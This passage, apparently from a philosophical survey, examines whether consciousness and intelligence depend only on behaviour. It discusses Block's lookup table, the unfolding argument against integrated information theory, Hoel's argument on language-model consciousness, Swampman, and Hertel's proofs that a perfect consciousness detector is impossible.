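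Bennett is right that a program's performance depends on the interpreter, but this doesn't make every claim about software subjective. The same string of symbols can be a sorting program in one language and meaningless in another, but once we specify the language, whether it sorts correctly is a matter of fact. Similarly, we can test how well a chess program plays on a particular computer against particular opponents. The problem is more serious for AIXI, because there is no obvious standard language and the choice of language affects which agent counts as most intelligent.

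Bennett's alternative treats the agent as part of its environment. It starts from a finite vocabulary of facts that a particular system, such as one computer, can realise. The agent should choose the "weakest" policy that fits the examples so far, instead of the one with the shortest description. The weakest policy is the one compatible with the most possible outcomes. Bennett cites a proof that no other rule learns from fewer examples.

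The proof assumes that all tasks expressible in the vocabulary are equally likely. Bennett argues that any other assumption would mean the environment favours some goals over others. But different vocabularies can express different tasks, so treating all expressible tasks as equally likely is also a choice that depends on how we describe the system. Bennett also compares vocabularies to derive an upper limit on intelligence, which he says no real system can reach. He suggests that artificial general intelligence will therefore be safer than people have theorised. This doesn't follow, because a system could fall well short of the limit and still be dangerous.

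### When a physical system runs a program

All of this assumes that we can tell which program a physical system is running. On the simplest account, a system runs a program if we can match its physical states to the program's states so that they occur in the right order. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computation in Physical Systems* uses an example to show that this account counts too many systems as running programs. The morning sun warms a rock from temperature T to T + 1, T + 2 and T + 3. If we label the first and third temperatures 0 and the others 1, then on this account the rock has run a program that produces 0101.

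Hilary Putnam generalised this argument in 1988. He assumed that an ordinary object is never in the same total physical state twice. We can then divide any period into intervals and label the object's states in each interval with the state a given finite automaton would be in. According to Putnam, every ordinary object therefore runs every finite automaton that takes no inputs. Searle (1990), in *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?*, similarly claimed that the wall behind him was running the word processor WordStar, because some pattern of molecular movements in it had the right structure. If running the right program were enough to have a mind, rocks and walls would have minds too.

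Chalmers (1996), in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, replied that the labels describe only what happened on one occasion. To run a program, a system must move to the right next state whenever it is in a given state. The rock fails this test because it would cool down if it were at temperature T in the evening. The system must also have physical states for the parts of the program that this run did not use.

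However, Chalmers found that an object can easily meet these conditions if the program has no inputs. It needs only a clock, which reliably goes through a series of states, and a dial, which stays where someone sets it. We label the clock's states with one run of the automaton when the dial is at 1, with a run from another starting state when it is at 2, and so on until we have covered every state of the automaton.

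Inputs make this harder, because the next state also depends on the input. But a device that records all its inputs can still meet the conditions without doing the computation. Chalmers compares a device that always outputs 0 with one that tests whether each input is prime but also outputs only 0. Suppose we add a dial and an input record to the first device, and label each possible record with the state that the prime tester would be in after those inputs. Every transition is then correct, including those that never happen. The first device therefore counts as testing for primes, even though whoever chose the labels did all the arithmetic.

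Chalmers's solution is to also require that each component of a program's state correspond to a separate region of the physical system, and that the system respond correctly to every combination of the components' states. With three components, a device that relied on recording would have to copy the contents of all three regions into each region at every step. It would triple in size each time, reaching about 5 × $10^{47}$ times its original size after 100 steps. Chalmers concedes that his definition would wrongly count even this device as running the program, but no such device could exist in practice.

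The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a further condition, which Anderson and Piccinini proposed in 2024. The exact physical state must give us the same information about the course of the computation as its label does, no more and no less. The rock fails because its temperature also shows whether a 0 is the first or the second. The input recorder seems to fail for the same reason.

Searle thought that a stricter definition of computation could probably avoid the conclusion that every object runs every program. His deeper objection was that physics contains voltages but no symbols, so a voltage is a 0 or a 1 only because someone treats it as one. Alexander Lerchner similarly argues in *The Abstraction Fallacy* (2026) that dividing continuous physics into symbols requires someone who already has experiences, and that manipulating symbols therefore cannot produce experience.

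Chalmers answers that we can choose which computational description to use, but not whether the system fits it. This seems right, because whether changing one voltage would change another does not depend on an observer.

One remaining difficulty is that a system can fit several complex descriptions at once. Shagrir argues in *Computation, Implementation, Cognition* that such cases undermine the claim that running the right automaton is enough for a mind. Chalmers accepts that one object could have two minds.

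The other difficulty is whether a system's experience can depend on what it would have done in other circumstances. In 1989 Tim Maudlin asked whether blocking a connection that a system is not using could change its experience. If it could not, experience seems to depend only on what actually happens, but Chalmers needs the unused connections to rule out the rock. In *Counterfactuals cannot count* (2002), Bishop argues that every open system goes through the same sequence of states as a given run of a program over a finite period, so Putnam's problem returns if that sequence is all that matters.

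### Biological naturalism

Computational functionalism is the view that the right computation is sufficient for consciousness, whatever physical system carries it out. Seth defends biological naturalism, which holds that only living systems can be conscious, though some living systems may not be. On this view, two systems could run the same code and only one be conscious.

Seth argues that a simulated brain may not be conscious, just as nothing gets wet in a simulated rainstorm. A commenter on the forum post *Contra Anil Seth on AI consciousness* replies that a simulated calculator does add. Seth agrees that simulating a computation can reproduce it, so the disagreement is over whether consciousness is a computation, like addition, or something a simulation doesn't reproduce, like rain.

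One of the best-known arguments for functionalism is a thought experiment in which a person's brain cells are replaced one by one with silicon parts that have the same inputs and outputs. The person's behaviour never changes, and it seems strange that consciousness could fade in the process. Seth replies that exact replacements may be impossible. Neurons use nitric oxide, which spreads freely through cell membranes, so silicon parts would have to detect it in an infeasible number of places. Some neurons also fire to stop damaging chemicals from building up, which ties their signals to their metabolism.

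A functionalist can answer that this shows only how detailed the copy must be. If a chemical process affects how the brain works, the copy should include its effects. If it does not, we need another reason to think the process matters for consciousness.

Seth's positive argument starts from the fact that cells continually rebuild their own components, while computers do not. He connects emotions with the brain's regulation of the body, and this regulation with the way each cell keeps itself alive. He concludes that a conscious machine would have to be alive in some sense, though not necessarily made of carbon, and adds that he "may well be wrong". In *Biological Naturalism Without the Primacy of Prediction*, Godfrey-Smith (2025) welcomes the general approach but thinks Seth relies too heavily on a theory of the brain as a prediction system.

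In *Do Computers Have the Wrong "Substrate" for Consciousness?*, Eric Schwitzgebel distinguishes two versions of biological naturalism. In the first version, computers cannot match some ability that consciousness requires. Its defenders need to identify this ability and show why computers cannot have it. In the second, a computer could learn, plan and cooperate as well as a conscious animal and still not be conscious. Consciousness would then be unnecessary for these abilities. Schwitzgebel thinks this is possible but needs an argument.

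He adds that intelligent aliens have probably evolved from many different materials, and that it would be surprising if only those made like us were conscious. Anyone who accepts this but denies that computer chips could support consciousness must explain why chips are different.

Functionalism could also be false without biological naturalism being true. In *Defining Biological Naturalism*, Kleiner argues that most of the properties Seth discusses might not be unique to living systems, so a machine might have them without being alive. *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?* (2025) points out that someone could reject computational functionalism and still think digital systems can be conscious if their hardware has the right architecture.

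## Same behaviour, different insides or a different past

We can test whether a mental property is extensional by comparing two observationally equivalent systems. If one thinks and the other does not, then thinking is not extensional. Philosophers have described pairs that work differently inside and pairs that differ only in their past.

### Block's lookup table

Block (1981), in *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, attacked the idea that intelligence is the capacity to reply sensibly to whatever anyone types. By "intelligence" he meant having thought or reason at all, not being clever. He wrote "capacity" because an intelligent person may be paralysed or may choose to act stupid. His argument runs as follows:

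1. Two people can type only finitely many different conversations in an hour.
2. A large enough team could in principle list all the conversations in which one side's replies are sensible. To make the replies convincing, the team might imagine what a particular person would say, such as Block's Aunt Bertha.
3. A simple machine could converse by using the list. When a judge types a remark, the machine finds the conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and types the second line. After the judge's next remark, it looks for conversations that begin with all three lines, and so on. It can therefore reply sensibly to anything for an hour.
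4. The machine has no intelligence. Block compares it to a toaster, and credits its clever replies to the programmers.
5. So the capacity to reply sensibly is not enough for intelligence, which also depends on how a system produces its replies.

Block calls this conclusion psychologism. He admits that he has not quite shown that such a machine could match a real person, but suggests that the programmers could use a theory of Aunt Bertha's psychology to work out exactly what she would say. Pruss (2024) avoids the need for a theory. If there is a fact about what a woman called Alice would answer at each point in every possible conversation lasting a couple of hours, then a machine that stores all these answers is possible, even if nobody could ever find out what they are.

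The machine has no more replies after the time limit, so it is not observationally equivalent to someone who could go on talking. Block answers that people die, so no human can converse for ever either. A bigger table could hold enough replies for the longest human life.

The argument depends mostly on step 4. Block has no full account of what intelligence requires, and says only that the machine's processing lacks the necessary "richness". He supports this with the chess trick that Wegner used, in which a player copies moves between two masters. The player's brilliant moves are no evidence of his own ability.

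Anyone who thinks the table is intelligent can still hold that intelligence is extensional. One can also accept step 4 but reject the conclusion. *Behaviorism and psychologism* argues that the machine lacks intelligence because of the nature of its linguistic behaviour, not because of its inner processes. This seems hard to maintain for Pruss's version, in which the table gives exactly Alice's answers.

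### How large the table would be

Block roughly estimated the table's size. He assumed that there are $10^{15}$ meaningful 20-word sentences, a figure he called arbitrary, and that an hour's conversation contains 100 sentences, which gives $10^{1500}$ possible conversations.

The table can be smaller if it stores only one reply to each sequence of remarks by the judge. If the judge types half the sentences, the table needs about $10^{750}$ entries. The observable universe contains roughly $10^{80}$ atoms, so even with one atom per entry, there would be too few to store the replies to the judge's sixth remark.

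Simpler language does not help much. In *GAZP vs. GLUT*, Yudkowsky (2008) considers conversations of twenty ten-word remarks in a version of English with only 850 words. There are $850^{200}$ of these, or more than 7.6 × $10^{585}$. Counting only the judge's ten remarks still leaves about 8.7 × $10^{292}$.

Stuart Shieber used the size of such tables to defend the Turing test, in which a judge converses by text with a machine and a person and tries to tell which is which. In *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof* (2007), he tried to reconcile the philosophers' view that passing the test is not sufficient for intelligence with the strong sense that a machine that passed would be intelligent. He argued that passing can be very strong evidence of intelligence without being a logical proof. Scott Aaronson has similarly argued that the table's exponential growth matters, because a brain can hold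 a long conversation without growing.

In *There Can Be No Turing-Test-Passing Memorizing Machines* (2014), Shieber calculated the longest Turing test that a memorizing machine could pass, given the age of the universe. He then lowered the estimate because replies stored far away take time to arrive.

This shows that nobody could meet Block's machine, so if a system talks sensibly for an hour, we can conclude that it is not looking up whole conversations. We saw earlier that a known limit on a program's length can rule out a table in the same way. But none of this shows that the machine would have a mind if it existed. If intelligence is extensional, the table is intelligent whatever its size. Block therefore replies that his argument only needs the machine to be logically possible.

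We could instead include the size limit in the definition, and say that intelligence is the capacity to reply sensibly without an exponential search or an exponentially large memory. Block points out that anyone who adopts this definition has already accepted his conclusion, because it makes intelligence depend on how the system produces its replies. Intelligence would then be a non-extensional property.

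He also doubts that the new definition would work. If a system must avoid exponential growth altogether, people may fail the test, since the brain may only postpone that growth for long enough to be useful. If postponing it is enough, some compressed version of the table might pass a short test. He doesn't think a compact program has to be intelligent either. He imagines a computer that works out your replies by calculating the path of every particle in your body, and suggests, without a full argument, that it would not be thinking.

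### Where the table came from

Yudkowsky asks how anyone could have made a table that talks like a person. The obvious method is to run a detailed simulation of someone's brain on every possible input and store the results. In that case, he thinks, the table's remarks about consciousness come from a conscious process, just as a voice on a mobile phone comes from the person at the other end. Making the table would also have created an enormous number of conscious people, many of them in pain.

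Suppose instead that someone generated huge numbers of tables at random and chose one that talked like a person. Yudkowsky thinks whatever made the choice was probably conscious. If someone picked the right table by pure luck, he thinks no conscious process was involved and the table would not be conscious.

The table's origin explains why it talks about consciousness, but Yudkowsky thinks the table itself is unconscious however it originated. Block likewise writes that his machine would be just as unintelligent if a cosmic accident had produced it, because its processing would be just as simple.

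*On the Claim that a Table-Lookup Program Could Pass the Turing Test* (2014) proposes excluding from this thought experiment any table that sentient beings created by acting out responses to all possible inputs. Otherwise, we might mistake their minds for a mind in the table.

### The unfolding argument

Block's machine differs internally from a person in almost every way. A more recent argument compares a recurrent neural network, whose connections form loops, with a feed-forward one, which has no loops.

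van Bergen and Kriegeskorte (2020), in *Going in circles is the way forward*, note that we can replace any recurrent network that runs for a finite time with an equivalent feed-forward one, by making a copy of the network for each time step.

For example, a single unit can start at 0 and flip between 0 and 1 whenever it receives a 1. Its value shows whether it has received an odd number of 1s. To unfold it for three inputs, we connect three units in a row. The first unit receives the first input, and each later unit combines the previous unit's value with its own input. The outputs are the same, but no signal loops back. We would need a fourth unit to handle a fourth input.

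Integrated information theory classifies the two networks differently. It holds that a system's consciousness depends on how strongly its parts affect one another as a whole, beyond what they do separately. A number called Φ measures this. *The Unfolding Argument* (Doerig, Schurger and colleagues, 2019) explains that Φ is zero for every feed-forward network and above zero for every recurrent one. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026) gives Φ values of 0.48 for a mostly feed-forward network and 11,452 for a highly recurrent lattice.

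An unfolded network gives the right outputs only for as many steps as it has copies, so it is not strictly observationally equivalent to the original. Doerig and colleagues have another construction without this limit. They start with a feed-forward network and insert a high-Φ recurrent device that transforms the signals reversibly. They then add feed-forward layers that reverse the transformation. The new network computes the same function as the old one, but its Φ can be as high as we like. Φ is therefore non-extensional, and no series of inputs and outputs can reveal it.

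Doerig and colleagues argue from four premises that this is fatal to the theory:

1. The science of consciousness relies on physical measurements based on people's reports of their experiences.
2. For every recurrent system, there is a feed-forward system with the same inputs and outputs, and vice versa.
3. No experiment can distinguish two systems with the same inputs and outputs unless it measures their internal workings.
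4. We cannot assume in advance that some kind of brain activity indicates consciousness, because the link between the two is what we want to explain.

Causal-structure theories, like this one, identify consciousness with a particular pattern of interaction between a system's parts. Such a theory implies that the feed-forward system is unconscious. If its supporters allow that the system may be conscious, the theory is false. If they insist that it is unconscious, no experiment can support them, so the theory is outside science.

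Suppose surgeons replaced the part of someone's brain that processes sound with a feed-forward implant that sent the same signals to the rest of the brain. The patient would still describe sounds in the same way as before. A causal-structure theorist who claimed that the patient no longer heard anything could not cite anything the patient said as evidence.

### Replies to the unfolding argument

One reply is that unfolding a brain is impractical. *Integrated world modeling theory expanded* suggests that unfolding a brain-sized network for even a few hundred milliseconds might take "supra-astronomical resources". This seems too pessimistic for the method above, which needs one copy of the network per time step, or 300 copies for 300 milliseconds in one-millisecond steps. Compressing the whole function into a single layer, however, could take vastly more units.

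The same work notes that an unfolded network tends to behave differently from the original when someone interferes with it. Cutting a connection in a recurrent network can change every later step. The unfolded network has a separate copy of that connection for each step, so cutting one copy leaves the others in place. Doerig and colleagues can treat some interference, such as stimulation with an electrode, as another input that the unfolded network must handle correctly. But cutting a connection changes the network itself, so we can't predict the result from the fact that the two networks respond alike to ordinary inputs.

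A more important objection is that the argument would rule out too much, including functionalism, the view that a mental state is defined by its causal relations to inputs, outputs and other mental states. Doerig and colleagues think the argument does not rule out functionalist theories. For example, global workspace theory says that consciousness occurs when information becomes available throughout the brain, and Doerig and colleagues describe a feed-forward network that makes information available in this way.

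*When philosophical nuance matters* (Usher, Negro and colleagues, 2023) replies with Block's lookup table, which can produce the same behaviour as a person by a different method. Functionalists think the method matters. If it is unscientific to give different verdicts on two systems that behave identically, functionalism is unscientific too, and only behaviourism is left. I think this reply succeeds. The feed-forward workspace shows that unfolding can preserve what a functionalist cares about, but a lookup table does not.

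Usher and colleagues reject the fourth premise by proposing to test theories of consciousness on humans first, using brain measurements and people's own experience as well as behaviour. A researcher could learn which brain processes accompany experience in people, then use this knowledge to judge a system whose reports are less trustworthy. But the theories disagree about unfolded systems, and humans are not unfolded systems, so the results have to carry over to systems very unlike us.

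Herzog, Schurger and Doerig (2022), in *First-person experience cannot rescue causal structure theories from the unfolding argument*, answer that integrated information theory undermines its own appeal to experience. The theory starts from supposedly self-evident features of experience, but the 2019 paper describes a network that reports seeing a cat while, according to the theory, it is smelling ham. Herzog and colleagues argue that if experience can differ so completely from reports of it, we cannot trust the reports that the theory relies on.

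Whether consciousness is extensional depends on which systems are conscious. The unfolding argument is only about what researchers can test, so even if it is sound, it does not show that consciousness is extensional.

### Kleiner and Hoel's dilemma

Kleiner and Hoel (2021), in *Falsification and consciousness*, extended the argument to nearly all theories of consciousness. In a typical experiment, a theory gives a prediction about someone's experience from data about their brain. The experimenter separately infers the experience from what the person says or does. Write o for all the data, pred(o) for the set of experiences that the theory allows, and inf(o) for the one that the experimenter infers. There is a mismatch when

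$$\mathrm{inf}(o) \notin \mathrm{pred}(o).$$

Suppose first that the prediction and the inference are independent. We can then replace the person with a system that gives the same reports but works differently inside. The inference stays the same while the prediction changes, so the two don't match for at least one of the systems. Kleiner and Hoel conclude that, in this case, any theory with even minimal content is already false.

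If the prediction depends strictly on the reports, as it does for a behaviourist who identifies being conscious with acting conscious, then prediction and reports can never disagree, so no experiment could refute the theory. For a theory to be testable without being refuted in advance, its predictions must depend on the reports, but not strictly, which they call "lenient dependency".

A mismatch refutes a theory only if the experimenter's inference was correct. If a lookup table outputs "I am in pain", a functionalist will reply that the report is misleading. Kleiner and Hoel's conclusion therefore requires us to trust reports equally from every system. This is reasonable when we compare two healthy people, but much less so when we compare a person with a lookup table.

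### Hoel on language models and learning

Hoel (2025), in *A Disproof of Large Language Model Consciousness*, applies the dilemma to the language models behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. He compares a model with a lookup table that has the same inputs and outputs. He argues that a theory could call the table conscious only because of its inputs and outputs, since the table has nothing else that could matter, and that such a theory is trivial. A theory that calls the model conscious but not the table gives different predictions for systems with identical reports, so he considers it false. Hoel concludes that no testable, non-trivial theory can count the model as conscious, and therefore that it is not conscious.

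Any theory must make consciousness either extensional or non-extensional, and Hoel rejects the first kind as trivial and the second as refuted. He makes the same point with the shortest program that computes a given function. That program depends only on the function, so if a theory's verdict on a program always matches its verdict on the shortest equivalent, the verdict doesn't depend on how the program works.

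Hoel has to assume that some non-trivial, testable theory of consciousness is true to reach his conclusion. Without this assumption, his argument shows at most that we could not test whether the model is conscious. In *Did Erik Hoel just disprove LLM consciousness?*, jacktlab objects that Hoel also assumes two major positions are false: illusionism, which holds that consciousness as we usually conceive of it is an illusion, and interactionist dualism, which holds that a non-physical mind affects the body.

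julianrdcosta, in *Any Realizable Implementation of a Sufficiently Large Lookup Table Must Be Conscious*, raises the resource objection again. Pythia 12B, a fairly small language model, takes up about 40 gigabytes, but a table of its outputs for every possible input would take 1.8 × $10^{9641}$ bytes. Nobody could build the table and observe its behaviour, so julianrdcosta argues that there are no reports to compare. A reply below the essay defends Hoel's paper on the grounds that a substitute does not have to be physically constructible. If a machine would refute general relativity, the reply argues, physicists could not save the theory by pointing out that the machine was too big to build.

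The argument so far seems to apply to people as well. Hoel answers that people learn continually, while a language model's connections stay fixed after training. He calls a system static if the same input always produces the same output, apart from randomness and internal changes that inputs did not cause. A static table cannot replace a learner, because a learner may respond differently when the same input is repeated. Hoel proposes that consciousness requires continual learning, though he does not claim that learning is enough. He leaves open whether a language model might be conscious during training.

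A chatbot responds to what someone told it earlier. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that the model itself keeps no memory between calls, so the chatbot adds earlier text to each new input. Hoel does not count this as learning, because the model would give the same output probabilities for the same conversation every time. A comment on Hoel's newsletter, The Intrinsic Perspective, describes this as being "in a different part of the lookup table".

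But we can also describe a deterministic learner's whole life as a function from sequences of inputs to outputs. If the learner can distinguish only finitely many inputs and lives for a limited time, a box with a recorder and a table can give the same outputs throughout the learner's life. The recorder stores every input so far, and the table lists the learner's next output for each possible sequence. The box is not static in Hoel's sense, because the same input can produce a different output later.

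If storing inputs counts as learning, then the box and a chatbot that stores its conversations both learn, and the box has the feature that was supposed to separate people from tables. If learning requires something more, such as changes to a network's connections, then the theory makes different predictions about the box and the learner, even though they give the same reports and show the same evidence of learning. By the standard Hoel applies to other theories, that difference refutes this theory.

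Hoel objects that tables that receive the history as well as the current input are not proper substitutes, because they take a different kind of input. This is true of the table alone, but not of the box, which receives one input at a time, as the learner does. The language model is static only if we exclude its stored conversation, so the verdict depends on where we draw the boundary of the system.

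Hoel also asks whether a table could cover every possible history without being infinite. A finite table could do so for a limited life with finitely many possible inputs. It would be too large to build, but his argument about language models also relies on tables that nobody could build.

A related result does not close this gap. According to Closer To Truth's *O'Reilly-Shah's State Space Theory and Computational Dynamic Monism*, O'Reilly-Shah, Selvitella and Schurger showed that a static feed-forward network cannot replace a recurrent network whose connections keep changing. Hoel notes that many of their proofs assume limited resources and do not rule out a static system that contains all possible histories.

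So appealing to history does not resolve the theory's dilemma. Having outputs that depend on earlier inputs is an extensional property, and even the button device that outputs "no" after 1,000 presses has it. How a system stores the effects of those inputs is a non-extensional property. Neither property requires any particular past, since a system that came into existence a moment ago could start learning at once.

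### Swampman

In 1987 the philosopher Donald Davidson imagined that lightning strikes a dead tree in a swamp while he stands nearby. The lightning destroys his body, and by coincidence the tree's molecules form an exact physical copy of him. The copy, Swampman, walks out of the swamp, greets Davidson's friends in English, moves into his house and appears to write philosophy.

Davidson thought Swampman could not recognise his friends, because he had never met them. Davidson also thought Swampman could not mean "house" by the word "house", since he had never learned the word from houses or from people who used it. Davidson saw no way to credit Swampman with any thoughts, at least to begin with.

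Ruth Millikan and other philosophers reach a similar conclusion from evolution. They argue that what a mental state represents depends on its biological function, which depends on why natural selection favoured states of that kind. A state in a frog's brain may represent food because, in the frog's ancestors, states of that kind helped to catch food. Swampman has no ancestors, so on this view his brain states have no such functions and represent nothing.

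Theories of this kind imply that no test of present behaviour can reveal the content of thoughts. Swampman responds to every future input exactly as Davidson would have. Examining his insides does not help either, because every cell and connection is the same as Davidson's. Only evidence about the past, such as a film of the lightning strike, could show the difference.

Suppose one file contains a surveyors' map of a town, and another contains exactly the same bits because of random noise. A program would treat the two files identically, and a visitor could use either to find the station. Yet we might say that only the first is a map of the town, because only its contents came from the town.

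The main reply is that Swampman obviously has thoughts. If he walks to the fridge and takes out a beer, the natural explanation is that he wanted one and believed there was one in the fridge. This explains his behaviour as well as it would have explained Davidson's. If what someone believes makes no difference to what they do next, it is unclear why psychologists should care about it. On this view, the content of a thought depends on a person's present organisation and surroundings, and the past matters only because it usually produced them.

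Defenders of historical theories can accept that Swampman has no thoughts at first and add that he would acquire some by dealing with real houses and friends. David Papineau instead treats the theory as a scientific claim about what thoughts are in the actual world, like the claim that water is H₂O, so an imaginary being that merely resembles a thinker is no counterexample. Someone who claims that the concept of thought itself requires a history cannot give this answer.

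A historical theory of content might imply that Swampman's thoughts are about nothing, but it does not by itself imply that he would feel no pain if he burned his hand.

### What each theory makes the mind depend on

These cases separate four kinds of theory. Behaviourists hold that mental properties depend only on what a system would do after each possible interaction history, which would make these properties extensional. Functionalists hold that they also depend on the steps and internal states that lead to the behaviour. The program text can determine those steps and states if the machine runs the program correctly.

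Causal-structure theorists think the program's text is not enough to decide whether a system is conscious, because the answer depends on how the system's physical parts affect one another. Hoel notes that, under integrated information theory, a brain simulated on a computer would not be conscious, however faithful the simulation. The physical system also matters in biological naturalism, though for different reasons. In historical theories, the system's past matters too, and even a complete description of the present system may leave it out.

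| Theory | Person and lookup table | Recurrent network and unfolded copy | Davidson and Swampman |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviourism | Same verdict | Same verdict | Same verdict |
| Functionalism | Different | Same, if unfolding keeps the relevant steps | Same verdict |
| Causal-structure theories | Different | Different | Same verdict |
| Historical theories | Depends on the table's origin | Depends on their origins | Different |

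The first two columns assume that the interaction ends before the table or the unfolded copy runs out.

Some theories are hard to classify as depending on a system's past or only on its present structure. Cleeremans (2011) proposes that experiences occur only in systems that have learned to know that they are in certain states and to care more about some states than others. Swampman has no experiences when he leaves the swamp if this requires past learning, but he has them from the start if it requires only the kind of brain that learning normally produces.

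## Can a program decide whether another program is conscious?

If behaviourists are right that consciousness depends only on what a system does, there is a quick argument that no program can detect it. Formal Philosophy's *Consciousness, computationalism, and Rice's theorem* (2026) sets it out with three premises:

1. Consciousness is a property of computation.
2. Two programs that compute the same function are either both conscious or both not conscious.
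3. Some programs are conscious and some are not.

Given these premises, Rice's theorem implies that no algorithm can correctly decide, for every program, whether it is conscious from its text alone. Anyone who claims such an algorithm exists has to reject one of the premises. Rejecting the third makes detection trivial, because a detector can always answer yes if every program is conscious and always answer no if none is.

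The second premise, that consciousness is extensional, is the weak one. Functionalists can accept the other two and reject this one, because they think consciousness depends on how a program reaches its outputs.

Formal Philosophy makes the second premise seem easier to defend than it is by defining consciousness, in the first premise, as a property of functions. The second premise then follows from the definition. A looser version of the first premise, which functionalists would accept, says that consciousness depends on a system's computational organisation. This version does not imply the second premise, because programs with different organisation can compute the same function.

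The quick argument therefore works only if we assume behaviourism. Consciousness could still be undecidable without that assumption, because some non-extensional properties, such as never writing to a particular memory cell, are undecidable too.

### Hertel's assumptions

Hertel (2025), in *On The Computability of Detecting Machine Consciousness*, looks for an argument that does not need the second premise or an exact definition of consciousness. A detector, in this sense, takes a program and an input, always halts, and says whether the program is conscious at any point while running on that input. Hertel makes three assumptions:

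1. The right computation is enough for consciousness, whatever machine carries it out, and such computations exist.
2. Simple programs are not conscious. These include word processors, operating systems and the sort of algorithm that appears in undecidability proofs.
3. Consciousness is closed under simulation, which means that a program that simulates a conscious program is itself conscious.

Not all functionalists would accept the first assumption. In *Consciousness qua Mortal Computation*, Kleiner (2024) argues that if consciousness is a computation, it must be a "mortal computation" (Geoffrey Hinton's term for a computation tied to particular hardware) rather than one that a Turing machine can carry out. If so, no ordinary program is conscious, and the detector that always answers no is right.

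If the first assumption is true, some program becomes conscious and then halts. Hertel picks one, here called the conscious routine, that ignores its input and becomes conscious in the fewest possible steps. It accepts every input, and so does a trivial program that accepts immediately. The two programs compute the same function but only one is conscious, so consciousness is not extensional and Rice's theorem does not apply.

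We can also add the conscious routine to the start of any program without changing its outputs. A word processor could be conscious while it loads and then work as usual. Every computable function therefore has a conscious program, so Moyen and Simonsen's stronger theorem does not apply either. That theorem requires one function whose programs all have the property and another whose programs all lack it. It still does not apply if we compare running times as well as outputs, because the routine adds only a fixed number of steps.

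Hertel justifies the third assumption on the grounds that a simulation computes the same function as the original. This fits badly with the result above, because the conscious routine and the trivial program also compute the same function and only one of them is conscious. The assumption therefore needs a different justification. A functionalist could say that consciousness depends on the order of a program's states, and that a step-by-step simulation goes through counterparts of the original's states in the same order. But then we need to know how closely a program must follow the original's steps to count as simulating it.

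### Why the usual proof fails

The usual proof would use a program that runs a machine M on input w and then runs a conscious routine, so a detector's answer would seem to show whether M halts on w.

The problem is that M might itself be conscious. Suppose M simulates a brain forever. The detector correctly answers yes, although M never halts.

We could avoid this if we could first replace M with an unconscious program that halts on the same inputs. Hertel leaves open whether every conscious program has an unconscious equivalent.

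### The diagonal argument

Hertel instead adapts the proof that the halting problem is undecidable. Suppose that C is a detector that is never conscious. We write a program D that takes a program text p and does the following:

1. It runs C to find out whether p is conscious when its input is p's own text.
2. If C answers yes, D halts.
3. If C answers no, D runs the conscious routine.

When D runs on its own text and C outputs yes, D halts without having been conscious, because neither C nor the simple code around it is conscious. If C outputs no, D runs the routine and becomes conscious. C is wrong in both cases, so a detector that is never conscious cannot always be right.

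Prok (2016) used the same construction in an informal essay, *Life, The Mind, and Everything*, before the 2019 version of Hertel's paper. Prok also noticed that the contradiction does not arise if the detector C is conscious when D runs it, because D is then conscious too and "yes" is the right answer.

Prok concludes that any material theory of consciousness must be inconsistent or incomplete. This is true only if a complete theory has to prove, for every program, whether it is conscious. "A program halts if it reaches a halt instruction" defines halting exactly, though no algorithm can decide for every program whether it halts. A theory of consciousness could be complete in the same way, by defining consciousness exactly even if no algorithm can decide which programs are conscious.

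The proof gives little support to Hertel's suggestion that, in recognising consciousness, it "takes one to know one". It shows only that a perfect detector would have to be conscious while examining D, not that being conscious would help it. We can make any detector conscious by adding the conscious routine at the start. The detector then escapes the contradiction but is no better at examining programs.

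Hertel supposes, as an example, that certain computations cause the ghost of Napoleon to appear near the computer. By the same proof, no program can detect all such computations unless it can summon the ghost itself. The proof requires only that some routine has the effect, that simple code does not, and that the routine still has the effect inside a larger program. Hertel also applies the proof to particular experiences, so a perfect detector of programs that taste strawberries would have to be able to taste strawberries.

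The diagonal argument shows that no silent detector can always correctly decide whether a program ever rings a bell. A detector that rings the bell can't always be right either, because we could delete that instruction without changing its answers and get a silent detector that is always right. But we do not know whether we can always remove consciousness from a detector without changing its answers, which is the same open question that blocked the proof from the halting problem.

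Hertel also worries about a regress, in which trusting a detector would require knowing that it is conscious, which would take a second detector, and so on. But we only need to know that the detector is always right. If someone could prove that, the theorem would imply that the detector is conscious.

### Detectors with a step limit

Hertel's other two theorems are about whether a program becomes conscious within n steps. The first is that a detector for this is possible, given two further assumptions. These are that consciousness obeys laws of physics, and that a powerful enough computer can simulate physics and report which laws were involved, as a simulation of a cannonball might report gravity. The detector simulates a physical computer running the program for n steps, and answers yes if the laws governing consciousness were involved.

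The argument depends almost entirely on these assumptions. A computer may obey the same laws of electricity whether it runs a word processor or a conscious program. If so, no separate law would distinguish the conscious program in the simulation, and the simulation would need a test that picks out conscious patterns of activity. The argument was supposed to show that such a test exists.

If we had that test, we would not need to simulate physics. Under Hertel's first assumption, only the computation matters, so we could run the program for n steps and apply the test to them. This could still fail if consciousness depends on what the program would have done in other circumstances, because a record of one run does not show what it would have done.

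For any single value of n, a detector exists under the weaker assumption that consciousness depends only on the run. In n steps, a Turing machine uses at most n of its instructions and reads at most n cells, so there are only finitely many possible runs, apart from differences in the names of states and symbols. The detector can therefore check a run against a finite list of the conscious ones, which exists even if nobody knows what is on it.

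The second theorem limits the detector's own time. Suppose the conscious routine takes $\chi$ steps and the simple code that connects the parts of D takes p steps. Hertel argues that if n is greater than $\chi + p$, no detector that is never conscious can always answer correctly within

$$n - \chi - p$$

steps. The proof changes D so that it wastes $\chi$ steps after a "yes", along with any steps that the detector left unused. D then finishes in exactly n steps whatever the detector answers, and the detector is wrong about it as before.

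The simulation in the first theorem may take far more than n steps, so the two theorems do not show the extreme threshold that Hertel thinks they suggest, where allowing the detector a few fewer steps makes the problem unsolvable.

A detector with so little time must also fail for a simpler reason. In n steps, a Turing machine cannot read past the first n symbols of a program's text. Two programs can begin with the same n symbols of unused instructions and then differ in whether they run the conscious routine. The detector gives both the same answer, so it is wrong about one of them. This argument applies to every detector limited to n steps, conscious or not, if n is at least $\chi$, so it settles two questions that Hertel left as conjectures. When n is large, the diagonal proof also shows that the detector fails on a program, D, whose text is short enough for it to read in full.

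### Searching for the root of a polynomial

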